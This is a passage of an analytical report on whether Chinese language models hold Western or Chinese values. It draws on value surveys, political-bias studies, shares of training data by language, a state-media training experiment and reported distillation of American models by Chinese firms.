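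Negru and colleagues found that DeepSeek's power distance score fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese, a statistically significant change. Its answers showed less acceptance of hierarchy in Chinese, even though hierarchy is more accepted in China than in the United States.

### What "Chinese models" can mean

How Chinese or American a model appears depends heavily on the test. The large version of Qwen 2.5 was the most Chinese of the four models in the debate study, but *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) found the same version closest to the United States.

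That study, from the University of Osijek in Croatia, compared models from four countries: GPT-4o, Qwen, the Russian model YaLM and Jais from the United Arab Emirates. Each answered the first 45 questions of the WVS in its home language. The researchers calculated the distance between each model's answers and the average answers of 56 countries. Unlike the correlations in Haslett and colleagues' study, this distance reflects how strict or permissive a respondent is overall.

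Qwen, answering in Chinese, was closest to the United States, followed by Germany and Canada. China ranked 31st of the 56, behind Hong Kong and Taiwan. It ranked 34th for GPT-4o, so using a Chinese model and questioning it in Chinese raised China by only three places. The United States also ranked first for YaLM and second for Jais.

GPT-4o was the most liberal model, followed by Qwen, YaLM and Jais. The models also refused different questions. Qwen would not rate the importance of religion, and Jais and YaLM would not discuss homosexual couples as parents. This evidence is weak, because the researchers interviewed each model only once and asked whether neighbours of a different race or religion "bother people", which a model can treat as a factual question about other people.

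A third team, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), tested the same version of Qwen on political judgements. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate how favourable the writer was towards the person, from very negative to very positive. They designed this method to resemble ordinary use because answers to direct questionnaires can change with the wording.

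Compared with other Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Baidu's model leaned towards figures associated with economic strategy and central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at international users and rankings, and Baidu at the Chinese market. They found a similarly wide split in the United States, between Google's Gemini on the progressive side and xAI's Grok on the nationalist side. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the final version of the study in January 2026. Co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

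These results for Qwen are compatible, because the same model can reject a shorter working year, give tolerant answers about neighbours and write warmly about environmentalists. But a study that uses only one of these tests will classify Qwen as Chinese or Western depending on which test it uses.

Even models from the same company can differ. Two DeepSeek models lie far apart on *The Economist*'s map. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on Hofstede's dimensions, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and none aligned strongly with China. DeepSeek-V3.1 adapted to assigned nationalities better than the other seven, while DeepSeek-V3 did not come close to any country, with or without a persona.

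A finding that depends on one or two Chinese models is therefore about those products at the time they were tested, rather than Chinese models in general. This weakens the studies that report differences more than it weakens Haslett and colleagues' study, which covered ten Chinese models. A future Chinese model could also break the pattern without refuting the findings about earlier ones.

### Politically sensitive subjects

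Chinese and American models differ more clearly on China's own politics. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the language and the developer, it shows their maximum combined effect.

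DeepSeek's lean toward China is uneven. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, and higher still when asked in the simplified Chinese script that mainland China uses. Yet it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among countries, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest and China and Russia lowest. The Western models also rated China and Russia lowest, but gave both lower scores than DeepSeek did.

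DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before it answers, which offers a clue to how this happens. When it was asked to rate Xi, its reasoning included a note that the topic was highly sensitive and that it should avoid commentary on domestic policies. It then wrote in its answer that "we resolutely support" Xi's leadership. Chang and colleagues interpret the note as a trace of an explicit rule. The model could also have learned this caution from Chinese texts about leaders, which are similarly careful.

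More recent models differ widely. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China and published the results in October 2026. The questions called for free-text answers in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Answers scored from −1 to +1, with higher scores for agreeing with official positions, describing the government favourably or siding with state authority.

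*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) compares 25 models in its main ranking. The six most favourable to China were all Chinese, with DeepSeek R1 first. Below them, Chinese models were mixed with models from other countries. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, ranked above four Chinese ones, and the lowest-ranked Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, was below three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the areas of documented violations.

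The company's history also mattered. DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash ranked fifth and often refused to answer political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and instead showed their lean by endorsing official positions.

Most models, American ones included, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Chinese-language text, some of it from state media, may be part of the reason. Chinese models also generally became less favourable to China when they were told they were working inside a company in the United States, or when they were run as coding agents.

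Ozerov found that forcing the models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and that the models then reasoned much more often about which response the tester expected. Haslett and colleagues may have run into the same problem in their value surveys, which required a single number.

### Does similarity mark the subjects nobody trained on?

The political results suggest that Chinese models may resemble American ones on moral questions because their developers changed inherited tendencies only where they had a reason to. Suppose DeepSeek's model learned Western views of Xi Jinping and divorce in pretraining, and the company then trained it to be careful about Xi but never thought about divorce. The finished model would praise Xi, still rate Taiwan highly, and accept divorce, which is close to what the studies found.

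To test whether post-training can make a model favor one country over another, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models, four of them Chinese. They wrote short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one country shooting down the other's military aircraft after it enters its airspace, and had each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries so that a habit of choosing the first one named would cancel out, and asked the reverse question as a check.

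The base version of Qwen 2.5, in a smaller size than the other studies used, showed no significant preference for or against China. The post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Telling it to be as neutral as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it. Post-training can evidently strongly affect how a model treats China.

But this does not quite show post-training overriding a Western lean, because Qwen's base model had no clear Western lean on these questions. Bladon and Bent also note that their multiple-choice test may fail to detect preferences in a base model, so post-training might have exposed a preference that was already there. They also cannot tell whether Alibaba intended the change.

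A single national policy looks unlikely given the results for the other Chinese companies' models. Post-training shifted Baichuan 2 and GLM-4 in China's favour, but both ended up near neutral. It shifted Yi 1.5 slightly against China. All four companies face the same Chinese rules on public chatbots, though those rules don't cover every downloadable version of a model. So we can't infer from a subject's sensitivity in China that a given company trained its model on it, or that the training worked.

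Differences can also arise unintentionally. The three Western models in the study, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral, all became less favourable to China during post-training, though Meta, Google and Mistral probably did not intend this. A difference between two models on a subject is therefore weak evidence that either developer trained for it.

The effects of training also spread to other subjects. Qwen favoured China about as strongly in disputes over trade and airspace as in those over sovereignty and nuclear programmes. It even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland". A developer is unlikely to have trained a model on disputes involving invented countries. Training on one subject may therefore affect a model's views on another, so we can't assume that a model inherited its views on subjects nobody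 trained it on.

The push towards China on some subjects does not seem to have spread to all the others, which is the best evidence for the explanation. The larger Qwen 2.5 was closest to the United States on questions about family, work and neighbours, even though the smaller one heavily favoured China in international disputes. DeepSeek showed extra sympathy for Xi but still rated Taiwan highly. Developers can also change a model's moral values, as Xu and colleagues did when they deliberately moved models towards a set of Chinese social values.

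However, this explanation becomes circular if it counts every difference as a sign that a company trained its model on the topic and every similarity as a sign that it didn't. Similarity could also come from training both groups of models to be tolerant and avoid harm. Testing the explanation requires either independent knowledge of what a company trained its model on, which companies rarely publish, or a comparison of the model before and after that training. Repeating Bladon and Bent's comparison with questions about divorce and homosexuality would be a direct test. The explanation would have much better support if Qwen's base model already gave the American answers and post-training changed its view of China but not those answers.

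## Does English web text carry Western values into Chinese models?

English web text probably carries some Western values into Chinese models. It is plentiful, Chinese developers use it, and experiments show that a modest amount of training text can change a model's answers. But those experiments used Chinese text about Chinese politics, so applying their results to English text about topics such as divorce takes some guesswork.

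### How much English text there is

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main language is English on 45.14 percent of Common Crawl pages and Chinese on 5.19 percent. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar figures, 42.1 and 5.6 percent, and compares them with the languages' shares of the world's speakers, 18.5 and 14.3 percent. By these figures, English's share of the archive is more than twice its share of speakers, while for Chinese it is well under half.

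News text is skewed even more toward English. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes Common Crawl's separate news archive, which has about 507 million English articles and 16 million Chinese ones.

English may make up a smaller share of the web than of Common Crawl's archive. The research group OBDILCI tracks languages online, and its *WWW State of Multilingualism* put English at about 20 percent of all web pages in April 2026 and Chinese at about 19 percent. If that is right, the estimate that half the web is in English, which Haslett and colleagues cite, describes Common Crawl better than the web. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and it now asks speakers of other languages to suggest websites for it to crawl.

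| Collection | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Whole web (OBDILCI's estimate) | 20% | 19% |
| Common Crawl (Zhang and colleagues' count) | 45% | 5% |
| Common Crawl's news archive | 37% | 1% |
| Datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face, by size | 57% | 1% |

The Hugging Face figures, also from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, leave out multilingual datasets, most of which include English.

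A Chinese company with its own crawler could therefore find far more Chinese text than Common Crawl offers. Much of the Chinese text in Common Crawl is also spam. Zhang and colleagues took a 1 percent sample of the Chinese pages from each February crawl between 2021 and 2026, extracted the most frequent character strings, and had a language model sort them by subject using web searches. In the 2026 sample, 68.72 percent of the strings they counted were adult content. Adding gambling, games, video sites and gibberish brought the total to 79.52 percent, up from 34.83 percent two years earlier.

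These percentages probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted only strings of three or more Chinese characters, and most everyday Chinese words have one or two. Filtering also removes most of the spam, leaving less than 1 percent in some carefully cleaned Chinese collections. But it leaves a Chinese developer with less usable Chinese text from Common Crawl than the 5 percent suggests. English pages need filtering as well, so the final ratio of Chinese to English text could rise or fall.

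### What Chinese developers have published

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with mathematics and code as core parts. For long documents, DeepSeek favoured scientific papers and technical reports. It also enlarged the multilingual part to cover more knowledge from different cultures. The description gives no percentages by language, so we can't work out the ratio of English to Chinese text from it.

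*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, lists six categories of training data. For general web text, it cites the paper that introduced FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl. It mentions Chinese-language material under mathematics.

*PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) gives the amounts of English and Chinese web text used to train a small Chinese model. In the first phase of training, its developers used 609 billion tokens of English web text from a collection called DCLM-Baseline and 92 billion tokens of Chinese educational web text, a ratio of more than six to one. The shortage of Chinese text in this phase was partly their choice, because they had 442 billion tokens of it available and kept about a fifth, selected by a quality score. They kept all of the English text, which others had already filtered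 heavily. A model this small is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba does, but it shows that a Chinese team can end up with mostly English web text without any interest in Western values.

Korean developers have made a similar choice. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the data for the first stage of pretraining the Korean model A.X K2 was about 73 percent English, 15 percent Korean, 8 percent code and 1 percent Chinese. By the last stage, the English share had risen to 90 percent and the Korean share had fallen to 6 percent. Weighted by the length of each stage, about three quarters of the pretraining data was English. Korean has far fewer speakers than Chinese, so a Chinese developer wouldn't need to use such a high share of English.

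### Why a share of text is not a share of values

Most of this text has nothing to do with values. The English share includes Python programs, proofs about prime numbers and product pages for vacuum cleaners. The model's answer to a question about divorce depends on the text that touches on divorce.

A developer's language percentages can't show how much of the training text on a particular moral question is in English. Suppose a training mix is 75 percent English pages, 15 percent Chinese pages and 10 percent code, and that one in 1,000 English pages and one in 200 Chinese pages discuss whether unhappy couples should separate. Out of every 100,000 pages, 75 English pages and 75 Chinese pages would then discuss it, even though the mix has five times as many English pages as Chinese ones. These numbers are invented, and in a real mix English pages could outnumber Chinese ones by even more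 on this topic than they do overall.

English text isn't all Western, either. Many Indians, Nigerians and Singaporeans write in English, and so do governments that want foreign readers. Li, Haider and colleagues searched FineWeb for pages from state-owned or state-funded news outlets in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The English collection contained 2.35 million pages from Chinese outlets, more than five times as many as its sister collection for all other languages, and 8.26 million from Russian ones. But state media from all countries together, including the BBC and Voice of America, never made up much more than 0.6 percent of the pages in a crawl.

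Non-Western state media also have an advantage that is likely to last, because government-controlled outlets have mostly stayed open to web crawlers. The number of pages from editorially independent public broadcasters fell sharply in late 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Government-controlled outlets' share of state-media pages in English rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues count Voice of America as government-controlled after a reclassification in 2025, so that figure doesn't measure a shift away from the West.

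Filtering can change the balance again. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a filter against mass-produced and templated pages, which should have little direct effect on values. A filter against contentious opinions would have more. A company that wants a neutral model might drop any page that promotes the moral views of a particular region. It would then remove both a Chinese essay that urges wives to endure a bad marriage for the children's sake and an American essay that calls marriage obsolete. The remaining pages would include legal guides, encyclopedia entries and news reports, many of which treat divorce as an ordinary procedure. An American might find the resulting model neutral, while a more traditional Chinese reader might find it permissive. The filter could also remove one region's views more than another's, since its designers may not notice which of their own views are contentious.

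### An experiment with Chinese state media

*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence that training text changes a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies, five of them on China, where they could trace news stories back to the government departments that scripted them.

They first checked whether such stories end up in training data. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a government script and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. Then they searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection that draws on Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions,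 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Many of the other sites had presumably copied the text. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found that state outlets' own sites supplied just 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, although they searched a different collection. A count of American websites would likewise miss American writing that others had reposted or translated into Chinese.

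Commercial models had apparently been trained on the state material too. Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that material, and the models produced the other ten for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases.

To test whether this kind of text changes answers, the researchers used Llama 2 13b, which had seen relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

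- news that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date;
- a random sample of the remaining Chinese pages in CulturaX.

Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, each version should have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

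The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 percent of the questions in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, and so did the version trained on 64,000 random Chinese pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

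The matched news makes this convincing. The scripted articles moved the model further than unscripted articles covering the same events at the same time, which suggests that the effect doesn't come only from Chinese people writing more warmly about China. However, the percentage measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The model also saw the Chinese documents at the end of its pretraining, where they may have had more influence than if they had been scattered among trillions of other words.

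The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles. It was weaker in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker still in Korean. Answers in English also changed somewhat.

The researchers used that pattern to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training data they couldn't alter. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both Chinese and English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, without knowing which language each had come from. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. When a language model judged the answers instead, larger models showed a stronger effect, with 88.2 percent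 for Claude Opus and 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This comparison can't establish a cause by itself, since countries with a less free press differ from others in many ways, but we would expect this pattern if the Chinese results reflected a general process.

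### What carries over to English text

These studies suggest that American companies' models absorbed the Chinese government's views from web text, though probably nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted that. If American models can pick up views from the comparatively little Chinese text they see, it would be odd for Chinese models to learn nothing from the much larger supply of English text. The experiment also suggests that text about a subject can influence a model even when it makes up a small share of the training data.

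The effect may not be as strong for divorce. Waight and colleagues suspect that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training data and is used mainly in one country. English writing about divorce meets only the first of these conditions. It includes sermons, feminist essays, lawyers' advertisements and advice columns, which contradict each other and come from dozens of countries. A model trained on all of this learns a range of views. It may express the most common one, or post-training may determine which one it expresses.

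In Haslett and colleagues' surveys, prompting in Chinese made only a small difference to the models' answers. This is a more serious difficulty for the idea that English text is the main source of a Chinese model's Western views. If it were, those views should weaken considerably in Chinese, as the effect of the scripted news did when the researchers switched languages.

There are several possible explanations. A model that learns mostly from English may rely on it internally even when it answers in Chinese; Waight and colleagues describe English as an "internal pivot language". In that case, what the model learns from English would spread to other languages more easily than what it learns from Chinese. The Chinese web may also be more liberal about private life than the Chinese public. People who write about relationships online are probably younger and more urban than the respondents in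 a national survey, so Chinese text could teach a relaxed view of divorce. Or the Western answers may come mainly from post-training and depend little on the language of the web text.

A version of the Llama experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would continue pretraining one copy of a Chinese base model on English pages about marriage and family, and a second copy on Chinese pages about the same subjects. They would then ask both copies about divorce in both languages. If the English pages made the answers more permissive even in Chinese, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. If both sets of pages had the same effect, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that English text is special.

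### Do answers follow the language or the model?

Han and Liu found that answers differ more by language than by model, but both differences could be small. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the smaller role that Haslett and colleagues give language.

To measure the size, Han and Liu put each question to each model 300 times in each language and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of answer frequencies, $P$ and $Q$, with their average, $M$:

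$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between a model's English and Chinese answers runs from 0, when the answer frequencies are identical, to 1, when the answers never overlap. It was close to 0 for most questions and much higher for a minority.

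A noticeable shift can occur even when the measure is near 0. If a model agrees with a statement 80 percent of the time in English and 60 percent of the time in Chinese, the divergence is only 0.035. The measure also ignores the order of the options, so a model that always rates divorce 5 out of 10 in English and always 6 in Chinese gets the maximum of 1, although its opinion has barely changed. Neither a low nor a high value is much evidence of whether the Chinese answers are more like those of Chinese people.

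Han and Liu placed models and people on a common ideological scale. The human respondents were clearly separate from the models in English and in both Chinese scripts, so switching to Chinese moved the models along the scale but did not make them match typical Chinese respondents.

In Haslett and colleagues' World Values Survey data, language also had about five times as large an effect as the developer. The effect of language looks dominant in Han and Liu's study because the models differ so little from each other, but it looks small in Haslett and colleagues' study because the gap between Chinese and American respondents is so much larger than it.

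The clustering is consistent with developers in both countries training on similar text in each language, but it doesn't prove that they do. The shared Chinese wording may be slightly stronger or weaker than the English, which would shift every model in the same way, whatever its training data.

### Rich countries or Western ones?

If the models get their values from English text, they should most resemble the people who write most of it. In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested a related idea using 47 World Values Survey questions and respondents from 64 countries and territories. They asked OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Instruct to answer as an average person living in an unspecified country. For each question, they calculated how much probability would have to move between the options, and how far, for the model's answers to match those of a country's population.

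They then estimated how well five national characteristics predicted this distance: being Western, education, industrialisation, wealth and democracy. With the others held constant, only wealth (standardised coefficient −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) detectably predicted it. The model was closer to richer countries and to Western ones.

Wealth probably matters in addition to being Western, but Qi and colleagues' results don't firmly support their claim that it is the strongest predictor. The coefficients for wealth and being Western differ by 0.15, and their p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 on each. Rich countries also tend to be Western, so the two influences are hard to separate with 64 cases.

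They also looked for signs that training data was responsible. Since OpenAI had not published the data, they used three substitutes for a country's presence in it: its number of internet users, the percentage of its population online, and a rating of how free its internet is. The number of users had no detectable relationship with similarity to the model, though it should have had one if every user contributed equally to the training text. But the number of users is a poor substitute, because China's enormous online population produces only about 5 percent of the pages in Common Crawl. Similarity was linked to a country's wealth and to its being Western, and internet freedom accounted for part of both links. This may be because people in freer countries leave more of their real opinions online for models to learn from. But they may also just hold more liberal opinions, which the model could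 have picked up in post-training.

When Qi and colleagues told the model which country's people to imitate, it matched a group of major East Asian societies and Russia about as well as a group with the United States and much of Western Europe. The usual contrast between Western and non-Western values would suggest a worse match for East Asia. The result shows that the model can imitate East Asians, which is different from resembling them by default, and it comes from one old American model. If wealth also matters in newer Chinese models, part of what looks like American influence could have come from German or Japanese pages, or from prosperous Chinese people writing in Chinese.

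## How much do Chinese and American developers train on each other's models?

Developers in both countries train on text from the other country's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and researchers at Alibaba have described training Qwen models on GPT-4's output. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a far larger scale. The American chip company NVIDIA documents training its models on hundreds of billions of tokens produced with Qwen's help. The published figures don't give a total for either direction, but they suggest that this text is a small part of pretraining and could be a large part of post-training.

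### OpenAI's answers in DeepSeek's web pages

In September 2025, DeepSeek described its training data in material released with a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that scores AI companies on what they disclose, quotes the main passages in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek said it trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it said some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding OpenAI text during the "cooldown", the last stretch of pretraining, for which developers often save their best data.

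"No synthetic data" here can only mean that DeepSeek did not add any deliberately, because OpenAI's models wrote some of the text it crawled. The same would be true of almost any company that crawled the web after 2022. Google's and Anthropic's crawlers, for example, can also collect ChatGPT's answers. Training on such text by accident could therefore make newer models a little more like ChatGPT in every country, not only in China.

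In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 learned to reason mainly by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, could not be completely sure, but said other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's examples.

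Reasoning examples matter less for values, though, than the rest of the data. A program can check an algebra answer and reward the model for getting it right, but there is no correct answer to whether an unhappy couple should separate. For material other than reasoning, DeepSeek trained R1 on examples reused from the post-training of DeepSeek-V3, and neither of the company's denials covers who or what wrote them. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because the statement does not fully account for the data used between V3 and R1. DeepSeek's general disclosure also mentions datasets licensed from other companies, which it does not name.

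### What Anthropic and three US agencies allege

A developer can train on an American model's outputs by accident, without any contact with an American company. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of deliberately querying Claude, in more than 16 million exchanges, to improve their own models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
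|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use, coordinating several steps or agents |

Most of this is technical work, and Claude has little reason to express an opinion on divorce when asked to fix a program. The experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues suggests that Claude's answers to such requests could still pass on some opinions.

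Two of DeepSeek's reported uses of Claude bear more directly on values. In one, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that Claude acted as a reward model. Scores for solutions to equations would carry hardly any moral content, but scores for replies to someone whose marriage was failing would steer DeepSeek's model toward the kind of advice Claude rated highly. Anthropic does not break the grading down by subject.

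Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism that would be safe under Chinese censorship, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Training on these replies would have made a Chinese model more compliant with Chinese rules, even though an American model wrote them. Text from an American model need not express American views, because the developer who writes the prompt has a lot of control over what the model's answers contain.

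Developers also don't always train on the answers. Anthropic believes the companies used some exchanges to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the student attempts tasks that the American model helped create and gets a reward for succeeding, without imitating the American model's replies.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, based on technical records and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. However, the counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies and argues in the same post that the findings support the export controls it favours. The counts also cover only exchanges with Anthropic's models, so the total for all American models could be higher.

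The US government made a broader accusation in a September 2026 advisory. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

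The advisory identifies which American models particular Chinese developers allegedly used. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Alibaba allegedly used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming, customer-service dialogue and character creation. The agencies say the skills DeepSeek sought included legal work, question answering, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities". This list is more relevant to values than Anthropic's, because a model that learns to coach people by imitating an American assistant learns from it how to give advice.

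In the DeepSeek entry, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period had ended. Neither could have been used to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025, though the agencies may be including later updates to R1 and V3. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, object that the advisory offered no evidence.

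These campaigns also began in late 2024, too late to have affected some of the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested. Their ten models included Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, which both came out in 2023. All ten were closer to Americans than to Chinese people on the moral foundations questionnaire. The developers of Baichuan2 and Yi-34B may still have trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, on purpose or by accident.

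### What Chinese researchers have published

Chinese researchers' own descriptions of the practice are better evidence. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

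In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train Alibaba's largest Qwen 2.5 model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported a more systematic method. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for AI agents that work together on programming problems. These plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

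These papers show that the practice exists and that Alibaba's researchers take part in it, but they don't show that the models in the value surveys learned this way. The Shanghai team trained its own copy of Qwen 2.5, so its examples could not have affected the version that Alibaba had already released and other researchers surveyed. Alibaba's paper is about smaller models, and its method may or may not become part of a product.

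A former Alibaba engineer explained to Reuters the appeal of training on an American model's answers. The American model answers a difficult question once, and the team keeps the useful answers and can use them repeatedly to train a local model. For a company short of computing power, this helps because it takes less computation than having its own model discover the solution. The engineer's explanation is about skill, as are nearly all the examples in the review, so any values that came with the answers were a by-product.

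### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory the day after its release. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies worldwide use to let models learn from one another. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not address whether any of the six companies had trained on Claude's or GPT's answers. The ministry may not need to address this in the legal dispute, but it is the only part of the accusation that matters for determining where a model's values came from.

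Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in July the ministry had also made a factual argument, that leading Chinese and American models come out so close together that there would be little time to copy one from the other. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a Chinese company waits for an American model and then reproduces it, but a weaker one to the idea that it adds answers from a new American model to a model already in training. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

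The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Resolving this dispute about ability would not settle the question about values. A model could have learned a lot of its programming skill from Claude but none of its views on marriage. Even a model that got most of its skill from its own developers' engineering could have picked up its manner of giving advice from a few thousand of Claude's replies.

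### 150,000 exchanges against 14.8 trillion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, by the figure that Stanford CRFM cites. Compared with that, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are almost nothing. Suppose that each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of usable text, which is roughly 750 English words, and that DeepSeek kept all of it:

$$\frac{150{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{14.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.00001 = 0.001\%$$

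The table assumes 1,000 tokens per answer throughout, which is a guess. Long reasoning or programming answers could run to 10,000 tokens, which would raise the share to 0.01 percent. The table compares all three companies' token totals with the size of DeepSeek's corpus.

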